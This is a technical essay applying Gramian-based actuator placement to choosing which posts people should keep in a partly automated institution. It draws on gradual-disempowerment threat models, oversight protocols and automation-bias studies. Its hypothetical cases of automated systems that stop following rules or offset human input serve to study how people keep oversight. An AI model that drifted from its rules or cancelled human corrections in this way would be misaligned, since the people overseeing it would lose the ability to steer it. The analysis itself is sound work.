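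Shares also give an upper bound for placement. The Gramian of any k sites at full strength is k times the Gramian of the same sites with shares of 1/k each, so its log determinant is at most n log k plus the largest log determinant over all shares. For one site in the two-node example, this bound is log(1/12), or −2.48, which is closer to the actual best of −2.77 than the earlier bound of −1.16 from the remaining greedy gains.

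### The match with experimental design

Statisticians have solved the same optimisation problem since the 1950s. Suppose an experimenter estimates several unknown parameters from measurements taken under different conditions. If a fraction w_i of the measurements uses condition i, the information matrix is M(w) = Σ w_i M_i, where M_i is the information matrix for condition i. A D-optimal design maximises log det M(w), which minimises the volume of the region of uncertainty. An A-optimal design minimises tr(M(w)⁻¹), the total variance of the estimates.

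Sato showed in February 2026 that the volumetric score corresponds to D-optimality and the average-energy score to A-optimality. This explains why a change of units can alter the average-energy score but not the volumetric one. Statisticians already knew that D-optimal designs don't depend on the choice of units and that A-optimal designs generally do.

The two problems differ in whether the answer is unique. Experimenters often have many more conditions than parameters, and different mixtures can then produce the same information matrix. For a stable network with an input at every node, different shares always produce different infinite-horizon Gramians. Suppose two lists of shares have the same Gramian, and let z be their difference, so that the sum of z_i W_i is zero. Adding up the Lyapunov equations with weights z_i then gives diag(z) = 0, so the lists are identical. Both metrics are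 strictly convex or concave in W, so all optimal lists must have the same Gramian. There is therefore only one optimal list, which makes a node's share in it a well-defined measure of the node's importance.

### Where the two scores disagree

Controllability scores also depend on the time horizon T, which has no counterpart in experimental design. Sato gives the example of two unconnected nodes, one that never decays and one that decays at rate 1. The volumetric score gives each node a share of 0.5 at every horizon. The average-energy score gives the node that never decays a share of 0.40 at T = 1 and 0.07 at T = 100, and the share approaches zero as T grows. Inputs to that node accumulate, so with enough time even a weak actuator can move it with little energy, and strengthening the actuator at the other node lowers the average energy more.

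The same effect appears in a ten-node network where node 9 receives no links and has no decay of its own.

| Share of node 9 | T = 1 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Volumetric score | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| Average-energy score | 0.091 | 0.002 |
| Average-energy score, node 9 decaying at rate 1 | 0.132 | 0.195 |

Adding decay at node 9 moves it from last to first when nodes are ranked by average energy over the long horizon. Cowan and colleagues similarly pointed out that the number of driver nodes depends on what a node does when left alone.

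The scores disagree on brain networks too. In the 2025 paper on targeted intervention, Sato used maps of the connections between 90 brain regions in 88 people. In the model, activity spreads along these connections. For each score and horizon, Sato selected the 30 regions with the highest average scores, then computed shares for steering only those regions.

| Score | Five regions with the largest shares |
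|---|---|
| Average energy, T = 1 and T = 100 | left and right superior frontal gyrus, right precuneus, left and right putamen |
| Volumetric, T = 1 | left middle orbital gyrus, right posterior cingulum, left cuneus, left and right pallidum |
| Volumetric, T = 100 | right olfactory cortex, left and right amygdala, left and right Heschl's gyrus |

No region appears in more than one row. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because each row started from a different group of 30 regions.

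The volumetric rankings are also less reliable than they seem. If A is symmetric and every node counts, all nodes have the same volumetric score, because with equal shares W commutes with exp(At) and every g_i in the optimality test equals n. The brain matrices are nearly symmetric, so which regions make the top 30 by volumetric score depends on small asymmetries in the data. The score is therefore of little use for ranking sites in a nearly symmetric network.

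### Scores for particular outcomes and tasks

Sato's targeted scores are the shares optimised for the Gramian of the outcomes, CW(p)C', instead of W(p). The inputs can be different from the outcomes. For example, each outcome could be the average activity of a group of nodes, and each input could be spread over a whole group.

With a single outcome, it is best to put the entire budget on the site with the largest CW_iC'. With several outcomes, the shares can differ greatly from the shares for full control. In a symmetric three-node network, the volumetric score for the whole state gives each node a share of one third, but if only two of the nodes matter and can receive inputs, their shares are 0.40 and 0.60.

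When only some nodes are targets, leaving the others out of the model would also save computation. Sato proves that if the approximate Gramian is within a fraction δ of the true one in every direction, at both the true and the approximate optimum, the resulting shares need at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the lowest average energy. With δ = 0.1, that is at most 22 percent more. In the brain networks, leaving out the other regions hardly changed either score at T = 1. At T = 100, the average-energy shares were still close, but the errors in the volumetric shares were about 5 to 13 times as large.

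The average-energy score gives every direction of movement the same weight. In *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention*, Sato (2026) instead weights directions by how often a task requires them. Let z be the difference between the desired final state and the state that the system would reach without inputs, and let M be the average of zz' over the tasks of interest. The expected energy is then tr(W(p)⁻¹M). Calculating M requires only the means and covariances of the starting and target states. If M is a multiple of the identity, the score reduces to the original average-energy score.

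Suppose the only task in the two-node example is to move node 1 and leave node 2 where it is. The best share for node 1 is then 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the average over all directions. Node 2 still gets 0.15, because its actuator cancels the spillover from node 1.

If the only task is to move node 2, the expected energy is 8/(4 − 3p). It falls towards 2 as node 1's share shrinks, but at a share of zero the system is no longer fully controllable, so no permitted shares achieve the minimum. Sato's theorems avoid this by requiring M to be positive definite, which gives every direction some weight. Optimal shares then exist for every horizon and are unique for almost every horizon.

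Sato also tested the weighted score on brain networks, where the task was to move towards a state that the volumetric score favours. The highest-ranked regions resembled those of the volumetric score, but the rest of the ranking did not. How an analyst describes the task can therefore change which sites rank first.

### Errors in the model

Yamada and Sato showed in November 2026 how to calculate the effect of a small modelling error on the shares. For a given change in A, their method differentiates the Lyapunov equations and solves one small convex problem to find the rate at which each node's share starts to change. An analyst most needs accurate measurements of the strengths of links with large rates.

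In the two-node example, if the link from node 1 to node 2 has strength b, the volumetric share of node 1 is 2/(4 − b²) for b up to √2, and 1 for any stronger link. Weakening the link by 10 percent from b = 1 lowers this share from 0.667 to 0.627, while the average-energy share falls only from 0.582 to 0.563. However, Yamada and Sato prove that for weak links the average-energy score is the more sensitive one if the sending node decays more than about 5.8 times as fast as the receiving node.

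The rates are reliable only for small errors. At b = 1, the volumetric share of node 1 falls by 0.44 per unit of weakening, so extrapolating to the removal of the link predicts a share of 0.22, but the true share is 0.5. Yamada and Sato found the same pattern in nine random networks of 100 nodes. The median error in the predicted change was below 0.6 percent when they weakened a link by up to 1 percent, but rose to between 22 and 73 percent, depending on the score and the model, when they removed the link. The largest error after a removal was 650 percent.

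Sensitivity also depends on how quickly the nodes decay. In a ten-node network, weakening a link changed the shares 8 to 35 times as much in a model with almost no decay as in one where each node decayed at rate 1. When decay is slow, a disturbance travels further along the links, so errors in their strengths have more effect. For the volumetric score in the slow-decay model, the most influential links were those leaving nodes with no incoming links.

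### Choosing sites at random

A determinantal point process draws random subsets, favouring those whose members overlap little. Each subset's probability is proportional to the determinant of the corresponding block of a fixed matrix. Kazma and Taha showed in 2026 that a Gramian can serve as this matrix, so the most likely subset of a given size is the one whose block has the largest log determinant.

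The block comes from the Gramian with every input in use, not from the Gramian of a set of actuators, and it measures how far all the inputs together can move the selected nodes. In the two-node example, the blocks for nodes 1 and 2 are 1/2 and 3/4, so node 2 ranks first, although node 1 is the better place for a single actuator by the log determinant.

For the Gramian of a chosen set, suppose we randomly draw n actuator-time pairs, with each set of n pairs having a probability proportional to the squared volume spanned by its vectors Aʳb_j. The probability that all n pairs belong to a schedule S is then det W_S divided by the determinant with every pair included. In the earlier dead-end example, this probability is 1/5 for the best schedule and 0 for the greedy schedule. Kazma and Taha suggest using such probabilities to find alternative sets of sites in case some selected nodes fail.

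## 2025 to 2026: placing human-held actuators in a partly automated institution

When an institution automates some of its work, it also decides where people can still influence it. Each post that a person fills is a human-held actuator. The person in that post, rather than an automated system, sets an input such as a rule, a budget or an appeal ruling. Placement theory offers a way to compare these posts by how much they help people steer the institution's results.

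Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI system tries to seize it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run them. A government that depends on human officials, for example, has to keep enough of them willing to carry out its policies. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, this dependence weakens, and organisations that hold back from using AI lose out to competitors. One failing system can also damage another, as when wealth from an economy that no longer needs people shapes the state. Small losses of influence could therefore add up to a permanent loss. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure human and AI influence, and regard mandatory human oversight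 as a stopgap.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists several objections to this argument, including that advanced AI may itself help people to avoid this outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, which it says assume uninterrupted progress in AI. However likely the worst outcome is, an agency that automates half of its posts still has to choose which half.

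### Stating the problem

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, at least in military AI. The Gramian can supply a definition for one narrow part of the problem. Suppose a linear model in discrete time describes the institution:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B_H u(t).

The state x lists quantities such as approval rates or spending, and H is the set of posts that people hold. The columns of B_H describe how those people's actions enter the institution. A describes everything that happens without them, including what the automated posts do. Over T steps, the Gramian W_i of post i is the sum of (Aʳb_i)(Aʳb_i)' for r from 0 to T − 1, and the human Gramian W_H is the sum of W_i over the posts in H. Given a budget of k posts, the problem is to choose the H that maximises

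f(CW_H C'),

where the rows of C pick out the outcomes that people care about and f is one of the Gramian metrics. We can call this score the steering capacity of H. Control energy now measures the changes that people make at their posts.

We use the matrix C to score influence over outcomes rather than over the AI systems themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defends a similar choice, arguing that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI.

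Because W_H is a sum over posts, the earlier theorems about greedy selection apply to any institution that the model fits, though it is a large assumption that the model fits a real one.

No published study appears to have chosen human-held posts in this way, though several have covered parts of the problem:

- *How zealots affect the energy cost for controlling complex social networks* (2021) uses CWC' to calculate the energy needed to steer opinions in a network where some people never change their minds. It doesn't choose which posts people should hold.
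- *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) includes networks of working relationships inside organisations. By the driver-node count of Liu and colleagues, at most three nodes were enough to control each of them, but all the nodes were people.
- *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations with differential equations. If capacity starts high, people can moderate how much they delegate. If it starts low, delegation reduces it further until nothing is left. The model treats capacity as a single number, so it can't compare one post with another.

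The example that follows is therefore an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding about any real agency.

### A benefits agency with four posts

Consider an agency that decides claims for benefits. Its state has four parts, each measured as a departure from current practice: how generous the rules are (node 1), how generously a scoring model rates claims (node 2), how many claims the agency approves (node 3) and how readily appeals succeed (node 4). The rules feed the scoring model with weight 1, the scoring model feeds decisions with weight 2, and appeals feed decisions with weight 1, because caseworkers adjust to rulings that go against them. Writing the matrix row by row,

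A = [[0, 0, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0, 0], [0, 2, 0, 1], [0, 0, 0, 0]].

Each node has a post, and the agency can afford to staff two. A change at any node lasts for one step unless somebody renews it. The table tracks a one-unit change at each post.

| Post | At once | One step later | Two steps later | Gramian | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | rules +1 | scoring +1 | decisions +2 | diag(1, 1, 4, 0) | 6 |
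| Scoring | scoring +1 | decisions +2 | nothing | diag(0, 1, 4, 0) | 5 |
| Decisions | decisions +1 | nothing | nothing | diag(0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Appeals | appeals +1 | decisions +1 | nothing | diag(0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 |

Each entry of a Gramian is the square of an effect, so an effect of 2 on decisions contributes 4. The Gramians are diagonal because a change affects only one node at a time. Three steps are enough to include every effect, so a longer horizon gives the same matrices.

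To maximise the trace, we sort the posts by their individual traces and keep people in rules and scoring, for a total trace of 11. Their combined Gramian is diag(1, 2, 8, 0). The zero means that these people cannot affect appeals. They have much influence over decisions, but most of it is duplicated because both posts act through the scoring model.

For the log determinant we need a baseline. Suppose people already have some influence over every node through complaints, the press and the courts, and that this influence contributes 0.1 times the identity to the Gramian. Moving any node by one unit through these channels alone would take 10 units of energy. Since the matrices are diagonal, each determinant is a product of four numbers:

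- rules and scoring: 1.1 × 2.1 × 8.1 × 0.1 = 1.87
- rules and appeals: 1.1 × 1.1 × 5.1 × 1.1 = 6.79

Greedy selection finds the better pair, rules and appeals. Keeping a person in the rules post raises the log determinant by 8.51, more than keeping one in any other post. Adding a person in appeals then raises it by another 2.62, compared with 1.33 for scoring. Appeals adds more because the person who sets the rules can already influence scoring but not appeals.

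The agency loses little influence over decisions by choosing appeals instead of scoring. Without the baseline, moving decisions by one unit takes 0.125 units of energy with rules and scoring, and 0.2 with rules and appeals. The lowest-energy plan with rules and appeals changes the rules by 0.4 in the first step and appeals by 0.2 in the second. These changes move decisions by 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, both at the third step.

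The next table gives the scores for all six pairs. Its last column uses the 0.1 baseline for an agency whose scoring model has stopped following the rules.

| Posts that people keep | Trace | Determinant, baseline 0.1 | Determinant, baseline 1 | Determinant, baseline 0.1, rules ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and scoring | 11 | 1.87 | 54 | 0.496 |
| Rules and appeals | 8 | 6.79 | 48 | 0.133 |
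| Rules and decisions | 7 | 0.617 | 24 | 0.012 |
| Scoring and appeals | 7 | 0.617 | 24 | 0.617 |
| Scoring and decisions | 6 | 0.056 | 12 | 0.056 |
| Decisions and appeals | 3 | 0.023 | 6 | 0.023 |

### What changes the choice

With a baseline equal to the identity, rules and scoring score higher, by 54 to 48. This baseline assumes that people outside the agency can already move appeals by one unit with one unit of energy, the same amount somebody in the appeals post would need. A person in that post then adds less, and it's better to strengthen the agency's influence over scoring and decisions. The choice switches when the baseline passes about 0.70, so an analyst has to estimate how much influence people have without the posts.

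The best pair also depends on the form of the baseline. Suppose people's existing influence consists of weak inputs at all four posts, each contributing ε times that post's Gramian. These inputs spread through the agency, so the baseline becomes ε·diag(1, 2, 10, 1) and already covers decisions much better than it covers appeals. Rules and appeals are then the best pair for every value of ε, including 1.

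Now suppose the scoring model stops following the rules, perhaps because the agency has retrained it on past decisions. The weight from node 1 to node 2 falls to zero. Somebody still writes the rules, but the Gramian of that post shrinks from diag(1, 1, 4, 0) to diag(1, 0, 0, 0), and the rules no longer affect anything else. With the 0.1 baseline, scoring and appeals are now the best pair, at

0.1 × 1.1 × 5.1 × 1.1 = 0.617.

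The larger baseline and the trace lead to the same choice. If an agency kept people in rules and appeals, its score would fall from 6.79 to 0.133 even though people held the same posts as before, so counting those posts would not reveal the loss.

When a link only partly fails, greedy selection can choose a worse pair of posts. If the weight from rules to scoring is 0.5, the scoring model makes only half the adjustment that the rules require. With the 0.1 baseline, scoring is then the best single post, by 0.0451 to 0.0424, so greedy selection keeps a person there and adds rules next. This pair gives a determinant of 0.757, while rules and appeals would have given 0.889. Greedy selection still achieves 98 percent of the possible improvement in the log determinant.

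The choice also depends on which outcomes people care about. If the only outcome is how many claims the agency approves, the four posts contribute 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the best pair is rules and scoring under every metric. If appeals matter as well, the pair must include the appeals post, since no other post affects appeals. The second post can be either rules or scoring. The determinant is 5 in both cases, and no baseline is needed.

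The decisions post never appears in a winning pair. A person who approves individual claims can change only those claims, while people in the other three posts affect both their own node and the decisions node. The result depends on the assumption that a unit of effort produces the same size of change at every post.

### Other ways to choose where people stay

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on networks of people and AI agents, including the idea of putting people in the positions with the highest betweenness, which are those that lie most often on the shortest paths between other nodes. In the benefits agency, only the scoring model lies between two others, so betweenness favours that post and can't rank the remaining three. Betweenness also doesn't account for the strength of the links. Hemmatian and colleagues warn against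 any general rule for connecting the members of a group, because the same network can help with one task and hurt with another.

The closest published relative of the placement problem is choosing when a person should review an AI agent's work. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) consider an agent that produces a piece of work in T stages, with only K reviews possible. They minimise the expected squared distance between the work and what the person wanted, plus a review cost. In their model, the agent's error grows with the number of stages since the last review, and the review cost is higher at later stages because there is more to check.

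Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter. If a long gap comes just before a short one, swapping them leaves the total error unchanged but moves the review between them to an earlier stage, where it costs less. For example, suppose there are 11 stages and two reviews, the error grows by 1 with each stage after a review, reviewing halves it, and a review costs as much as the number of stages completed. The best plan is to review after stages 3 and 8, for a total cost of 27.5, compared with 28 for reviewing after stages 4 and 8. The rule doesn't apply to the stretch after the last review, which is shorter here than the gap before it.

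Their problem has a fixed number of human interventions, as actuator placement does, but one person with one intention reviews everything. The objectives also differ. A review is valuable if it brings the work closer to what the person already wants, whereas steering capacity measures how far people could move the outcomes in any direction.

*A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (2025) allocates a person's time among four AI agents that build software together. It requests human guidance when the expected benefit exceeds the cost and the agent's chance of success is below a set threshold. It predicts the benefit of each intervention separately, much as the trace metric scores each actuator separately, so two interventions that would correct the same mistake could both look worthwhile.

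Legal and political writers tend to start from the kind of decision involved. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that people must make however capable AI becomes, namely those that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement in context. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws a similar lesson from American administrative law, where Congress delegates to agencies for specific and limited purposes. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, sort decisions by risk. AI can make routine decisions alone, a person supervises moderate-risk ones, and a person makes the final choice in high-risk ones.

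By these criteria, a person should probably decide claims in the benefits agency, since a refusal can leave somebody without an income, even though this post has the lowest steering capacity. The two approaches differ because a claimant may be entitled to a human decision even if the person who makes it has no influence over the agency's general direction.

A designer can treat the legally required posts as fixed and use the Gramian to choose the rest. If a person must hold the decisions post and the budget allows one more, the rules post is the best addition under the trace and both baselines, as long as the scoring model follows the rules.

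*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from people on the loop, who monitor and handle exceptions, and people over the loop, who set objectives and review overall performance. It calls control in the loop the strongest and slowest kind, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when people have too many cases. In the agency, the three roles correspond roughly to decisions, appeals and rules. The Gramian ranking reverses the order of strength, because it scores influence over the whole system rather than the authority to settle one case.

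Another criterion is what workers want. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) compares workers' wishes with experts' assessments of what AI can do, on a five-level scale from no human involvement to essential human involvement. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that the study covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and points out that preferences don't show what happens once workers must work within the authority a deployed system leaves them. A worker may also want to keep a task that has little effect on anything else, or be glad to lose one that gives people their only influence over an outcome.

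### A protocol that scores roles one at a time

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, offer the most detailed procedure. They work at Santander bank's AI laboratory and designed it for decisions that an ordinary calculation of costs and savings would get wrong. A role passes through five gates in order, and the first one it fails determines the outcome. The risk scores run from 0 to 1.

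| Gate | Condition for passing | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | automation saves at least 15% | keep the person |
| Tacit knowledge | risk of losing expertise below 0.70 | keep the person |
| Resilience | risk of fragility below 0.70 | keep the person |
| Regulation | exposure below 0.70 | AI acts, a person supervises |
| Social capital | risk to trust and morale below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |

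A role that passes all five still gets a human supervisor if the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or more. For example, a role that scores 0.65 on all four gets a supervisor under this rule. The weights are 0.30 for tacit knowledge, 0.25 for resilience, 0.30 for regulation and 0.15 for social capital.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the protocol to four stylised roles. Invoice entry has an average risk of 0.10, so the bank can automate it. People keep incident sorting, which scores 0.82 on resilience, and software architecture review, which scores 0.80 on tacit knowledge. Coaching managers scores 0.83 on social capital, so AI may assist but a person decides. Automating each role would save 50 percent, so the bank would automate all four if it considered only savings.

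The protocol also projects risks forward. A role with a regulatory score of 0.62 that rises by 0.05 a year passes today but fails within five years, so the bank automates it on condition that it reviews the decision. The score reaches 0.70 after 1.6 years, but the protocol checks only one, three and five years ahead, so it sets the review for year three.

These gates account for things that a Gramian leaves out, such as expertise that nobody can write down or customers who expect to meet a person. But they handle overlap between roles poorly. The resilience score is lower for a role that has a manual backup, so two roles that back each other up could each look safe to automate, even though automating both would remove the backup.

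Rodríguez Arias and colleagues partly address this with a measure they call automation debt, the share of a process's working time that goes to automated tasks. It triggers a warning at 80 percent unless a regulator requires human involvement in at least one task. The measure depends on how long tasks take, not on their position in the network. Suppose the benefits agency spends 60 percent of its working time on decisions, 30 percent on scoring and 5 percent each on rules and appeals. Keeping people in rules and appeals automates 90 percent of the time and triggers the warning, unless a regulator requires a person in either post. Keeping them in decisions and appeals automates 35 percent and triggers no warning, although this pair has the lowest score on all three metrics in the original network.

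Nobody has yet tested the protocol against the results of real automation decisions. The bank's researchers set the weights and thresholds by consensus, and they acknowledge that two analysts could fill in the questionnaire differently. A study of past decisions is under way.

### Whether the person in the post can act

The exception for regulated tasks assumes that a legally required human is a working safeguard. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to change anything. It recommends testing reviewers' actual power to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to affect the outcome (the only one a Gramian measures), access to the relevant facts, self-control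 and suitable intentions.

Expertise can also fade while a post stays filled. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors. When the checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In a numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent.

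Gan and Gan's criterion requires an organisation to keep enough skill to detect a specified share of errors until new training takes effect. If people lose 10 percent of their skill in each period and training takes four periods to take effect, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill it needs. Some regulators already require practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active.

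The evidence for skill loss is suggestive. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain some of the drop.

We can model this concern in the benefits agency example by weakening the appeals post. If appeal rulings have only a fraction q of the effect assumed earlier, the post's Gramian shrinks to q²·diag(0, 0, 1, 1). With the 0.1 baseline, appeals remains the best post to pair with rules until q falls to about 0.5. Below that, the agency gains more steering capacity by placing a fully effective person in scoring, even though its human-held posts then have no influence over appeals.

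## Whether institutions meet the assumptions of the placement theorems

The guarantees for greedy selection require the human Gramian W_H to be a sum in which each post contributes a fixed term. This assumption can fail in institutions because some decisions need two signatures, automated parts may behave differently once people are in place, and a person may only pass on what a system proposes. Even where the assumption holds, someone still has to estimate the dynamics and decide which outcomes count.

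### Posts that work only together

Suppose a change in spending needs the signatures of both a policy director and a finance director. If people hold both posts, they can move the outcome of interest by 3 units, which contributes 9 to the Gramian. If people hold only one post, and the automated system in the other refuses every change, they can't move the outcome at all. There are also two minor posts, and a person in either can move the outcome by 1 unit without anyone's consent, so each post contributes 1.

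With two posts to fill, greedy selection takes the minor ones over the directors, for a total of 2 instead of 9. Weakening the minor posts makes greedy selection's share of the best total as small as we like. Without the minor posts, greedy selection has no basis for choosing at the first step, because every gain is zero. The submodularity ratio is also zero, because the directors' separate gains add up to 0 while their joint gain is 9, so even the weaker guarantees for non-submodular metrics give no useful bound.

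The damage depends on how much of each change the automated co-signer lets through. If it lets half through, one director alone contributes 2.25, and greedy selection picks that director first and the other second. Greedy selection finds the best pair whenever the co-signer lets more than a third of a change through. A lone signatory can also refuse to sign. A veto adds nothing to the Gramian because it blocks a change instead of making one, so an institution that mainly fears harmful changes should value some posts that score zero.

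Merging the two directors into a single actuator solves this example but only partly solves the general problem. The merged actuator takes up two places, and greedy selection has no safe way to compare it with single posts. Suppose again that there are two places. If a pair adds 3 and two single posts add 2 each, picking the largest gain gives 3 instead of 4. If the single posts add 2 and 0.1, picking the largest gain per place gives 2.1 instead of 3. Merging also miscounts people when pairs overlap. If a finance director co-signs with three departments, the three pairs need four people, but merging counts six.

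*Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree* (Feldman and Izsak, 2014) gives a more general method. An item's complements are the other items that can ever raise its marginal gain, and the supermodular degree, d, is the largest number of complements any item has. In its simplest form, the algorithm adds an item and all its complements in each round. It therefore has about k/(d + 1) rounds to fill k places, and each round closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best set. With ten places and d = 1, five rounds close at least 41 percent of the original gap. In general the guarantee is 1 − e^(−1/(d+1)), which gives the following shares if the score is otherwise submodular.

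| Approval rule | d | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| No joint approval | 0 | 63% |
| Separate pairs of signatories | 1 | 39% |
| One finance director, three departments | 3 | 22% |
| Four votes from a board of seven | 6 | 13% |

They also prove, assuming an unproved conjecture about graphs, that no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant share for every monotone function. The degree can make a problem look worse than it is, because it counts complements without measuring how much they matter. *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity* (2018) proposes finer measures for this reason. *Greed is Still Good* (2018) studies when ordinary greedy selection keeps a guarantee for scores that are the sum of a submodular part and a supermodular part. Greedy selection has no guarantee for the two directors, because its share in their example can be arbitrarily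 small.

Returns can also increase without any rule about signatures. Zhao and Cortés (2015), in *Gramian-based reachability metrics for bilinear networks*, study inputs that change the strength of links as well as the state of nodes. A manager who decides how closely a scoring model follows the rules controls such an input. They prove that an actuator then adds at least as much to the Gramian when others are present, so the trace becomes supermodular. For example, suppose a single node keeps half its value at each step, and each actuator has unit strength and can also change that fraction by 0.5 per unit of input. By their formula, the Gramian is 1/(1 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 2 with one actuator and 2/(1 − 0.25 − 0.5) = 8 with two, so the first adds 2 and the second adds 6.

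The effect was much smaller in their five-node example. The best pair of actuators had a trace of 20.98, while the two actuators' separate traces summed to 19.45. Ranking the actuators by their individual scores still found the best pair. The reported determinants show increasing returns when we add actuators to the strongest one, but their logarithms show diminishing returns. For the log-determinant metric, overlap therefore outweighed complementarity in these cases.

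A small institution can avoid the problem by having a computer score every possible set of posts, with the joint approvals included. Choosing five posts out of 20 gives only 15,504 sets. The institution still needs a meaningful way to score each set. Few institutions need the greedy guarantee, which matters for a power grid with 10²⁷ possible placements.

### Dynamics that depend on who holds the posts

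The matrix A includes what the automated posts do, so automating a different set of posts changes A, even if nobody reacts. The benefits-agency example left out this effect by using the same A for every pair of posts.

Suppose two posts act on one outcome, which keeps 90 percent of any change from one step to the next if people hold both posts. Each automated post pushes the outcome back towards its target and lowers this fraction by 0.4, so it is 0.5 with one automated post and 0.1 with two. Over a long horizon, the human Gramian is the number of people divided by 1 minus the square of the fraction, or 1.3 with one person and 10.5 with two. The second person adds about seven times as much as the first because the second appointment also removes the last automated correction, so even the trace of the Gramian is no longer modular.

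People and machines may also respond to a placement after it happens. In *Econometric policy evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the coefficients of an economic model depend on the policy in force, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy they expect. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, concluded that control theory can't be applied to economic planning when expectations are rational. In their example, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but would protect any houses that were there. People know this, so they build, and the government then pays for dams and levees. No column of B can represent this effect, because an input in a linear control model affects only later states, while here people change what they do today because of an input they expect.

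The argument holds even if everybody shares one objective and the government knows the effects of its actions.

Re-estimating the model after each change may not help. Suppose people can hold one of two posts, the first of which lets them move an outcome by 3 units and the second by 2. An automated system learns to offset 60 percent of their effect at whichever post they hold. The first post initially looks better, with a Gramian of 3² = 9, but this falls to 1.44 once people are there and the system adapts. A new estimate gives the second post a Gramian of 4, so the institution moves its people. The system then offsets their effect there, the second post's Gramian drops to 0.64, and the first looks better again. The institution keeps switching, although staying at the first post would have been better throughout. When Kydland and Prescott simulated repeated re-estimation in economic models,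 the process usually settled on a suboptimal policy, and in some cases it never settled and made the economy less stable.

The set found by greedy selection, or even by exact search, is therefore optimal or near-optimal only for the A that the analyst used. The guarantee compares sets of posts within that model and doesn't limit how far the institution can depart from the model afterwards. An analyst who can predict how the institution will respond should score each set with the A that would follow from choosing it. No theorem implies that such a score has diminishing returns.

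Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, examined how much this matters in practice for the US economy. Studies had found clear shifts in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates, yet simple linear models fitted to past data often seemed stable. Rudebusch generated artificial data from an estimated model in which people look ahead and the interest-rate rule shifts as it had historically, then fitted a model that used only past values. The fitted model was remarkably stable. The historical policy shifts were modest, and the coefficients were not very sensitive to them.

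This is the strongest evidence for treating A as fixed, but it covers only one economy and policy changes of ordinary size. Rudebusch also cites a 2001 study by Jesper Lindé that found significant shifts, but argues that the study's model fits real economies poorly. Estrella and Fuhrer, in *Are Deep Parameters Stable?*, note that researchers had put little effort into testing the critique. Automating half of an agency's posts is a much larger change than a new interest-rate rule, and an automated system that learns from its results may adapt faster than households do.

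### How much of a decision is the person's own

A human-held post contributes to W_H only if the person's own judgement changes the result. Liu and Xu make this a condition of meaningful control. If a doctor disputes an AI system's diagnosis, the system must accept the correction and act on it.

Suppose a person copies the system's proposal with probability w and otherwise decides independently. On average, only a fraction 1 − w of any change in the person's judgement reaches the decision, so the post's Gramian is multiplied by (1 − w)². An experimenter can estimate w by giving people correct and incorrect proposals for equally difficult cases. Copying is always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, while independent judgement is equally accurate in both, so the difference in accuracy between the groups is w.

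*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment that allows this calculation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy, correct suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Implied w | Share of Gramian left |
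|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 | 16% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 | 19% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 | 40% |

The suggestions were simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't carry over to ordinary practice, but they do show how quickly a post can lose its value. A hiring study described in *BiasLab* (2026) implies even more copying. People chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI, but with a biased AI they chose the group it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. If the choice was between two groups, w was as high as 0.8, which leaves 4 percent of the Gramian.

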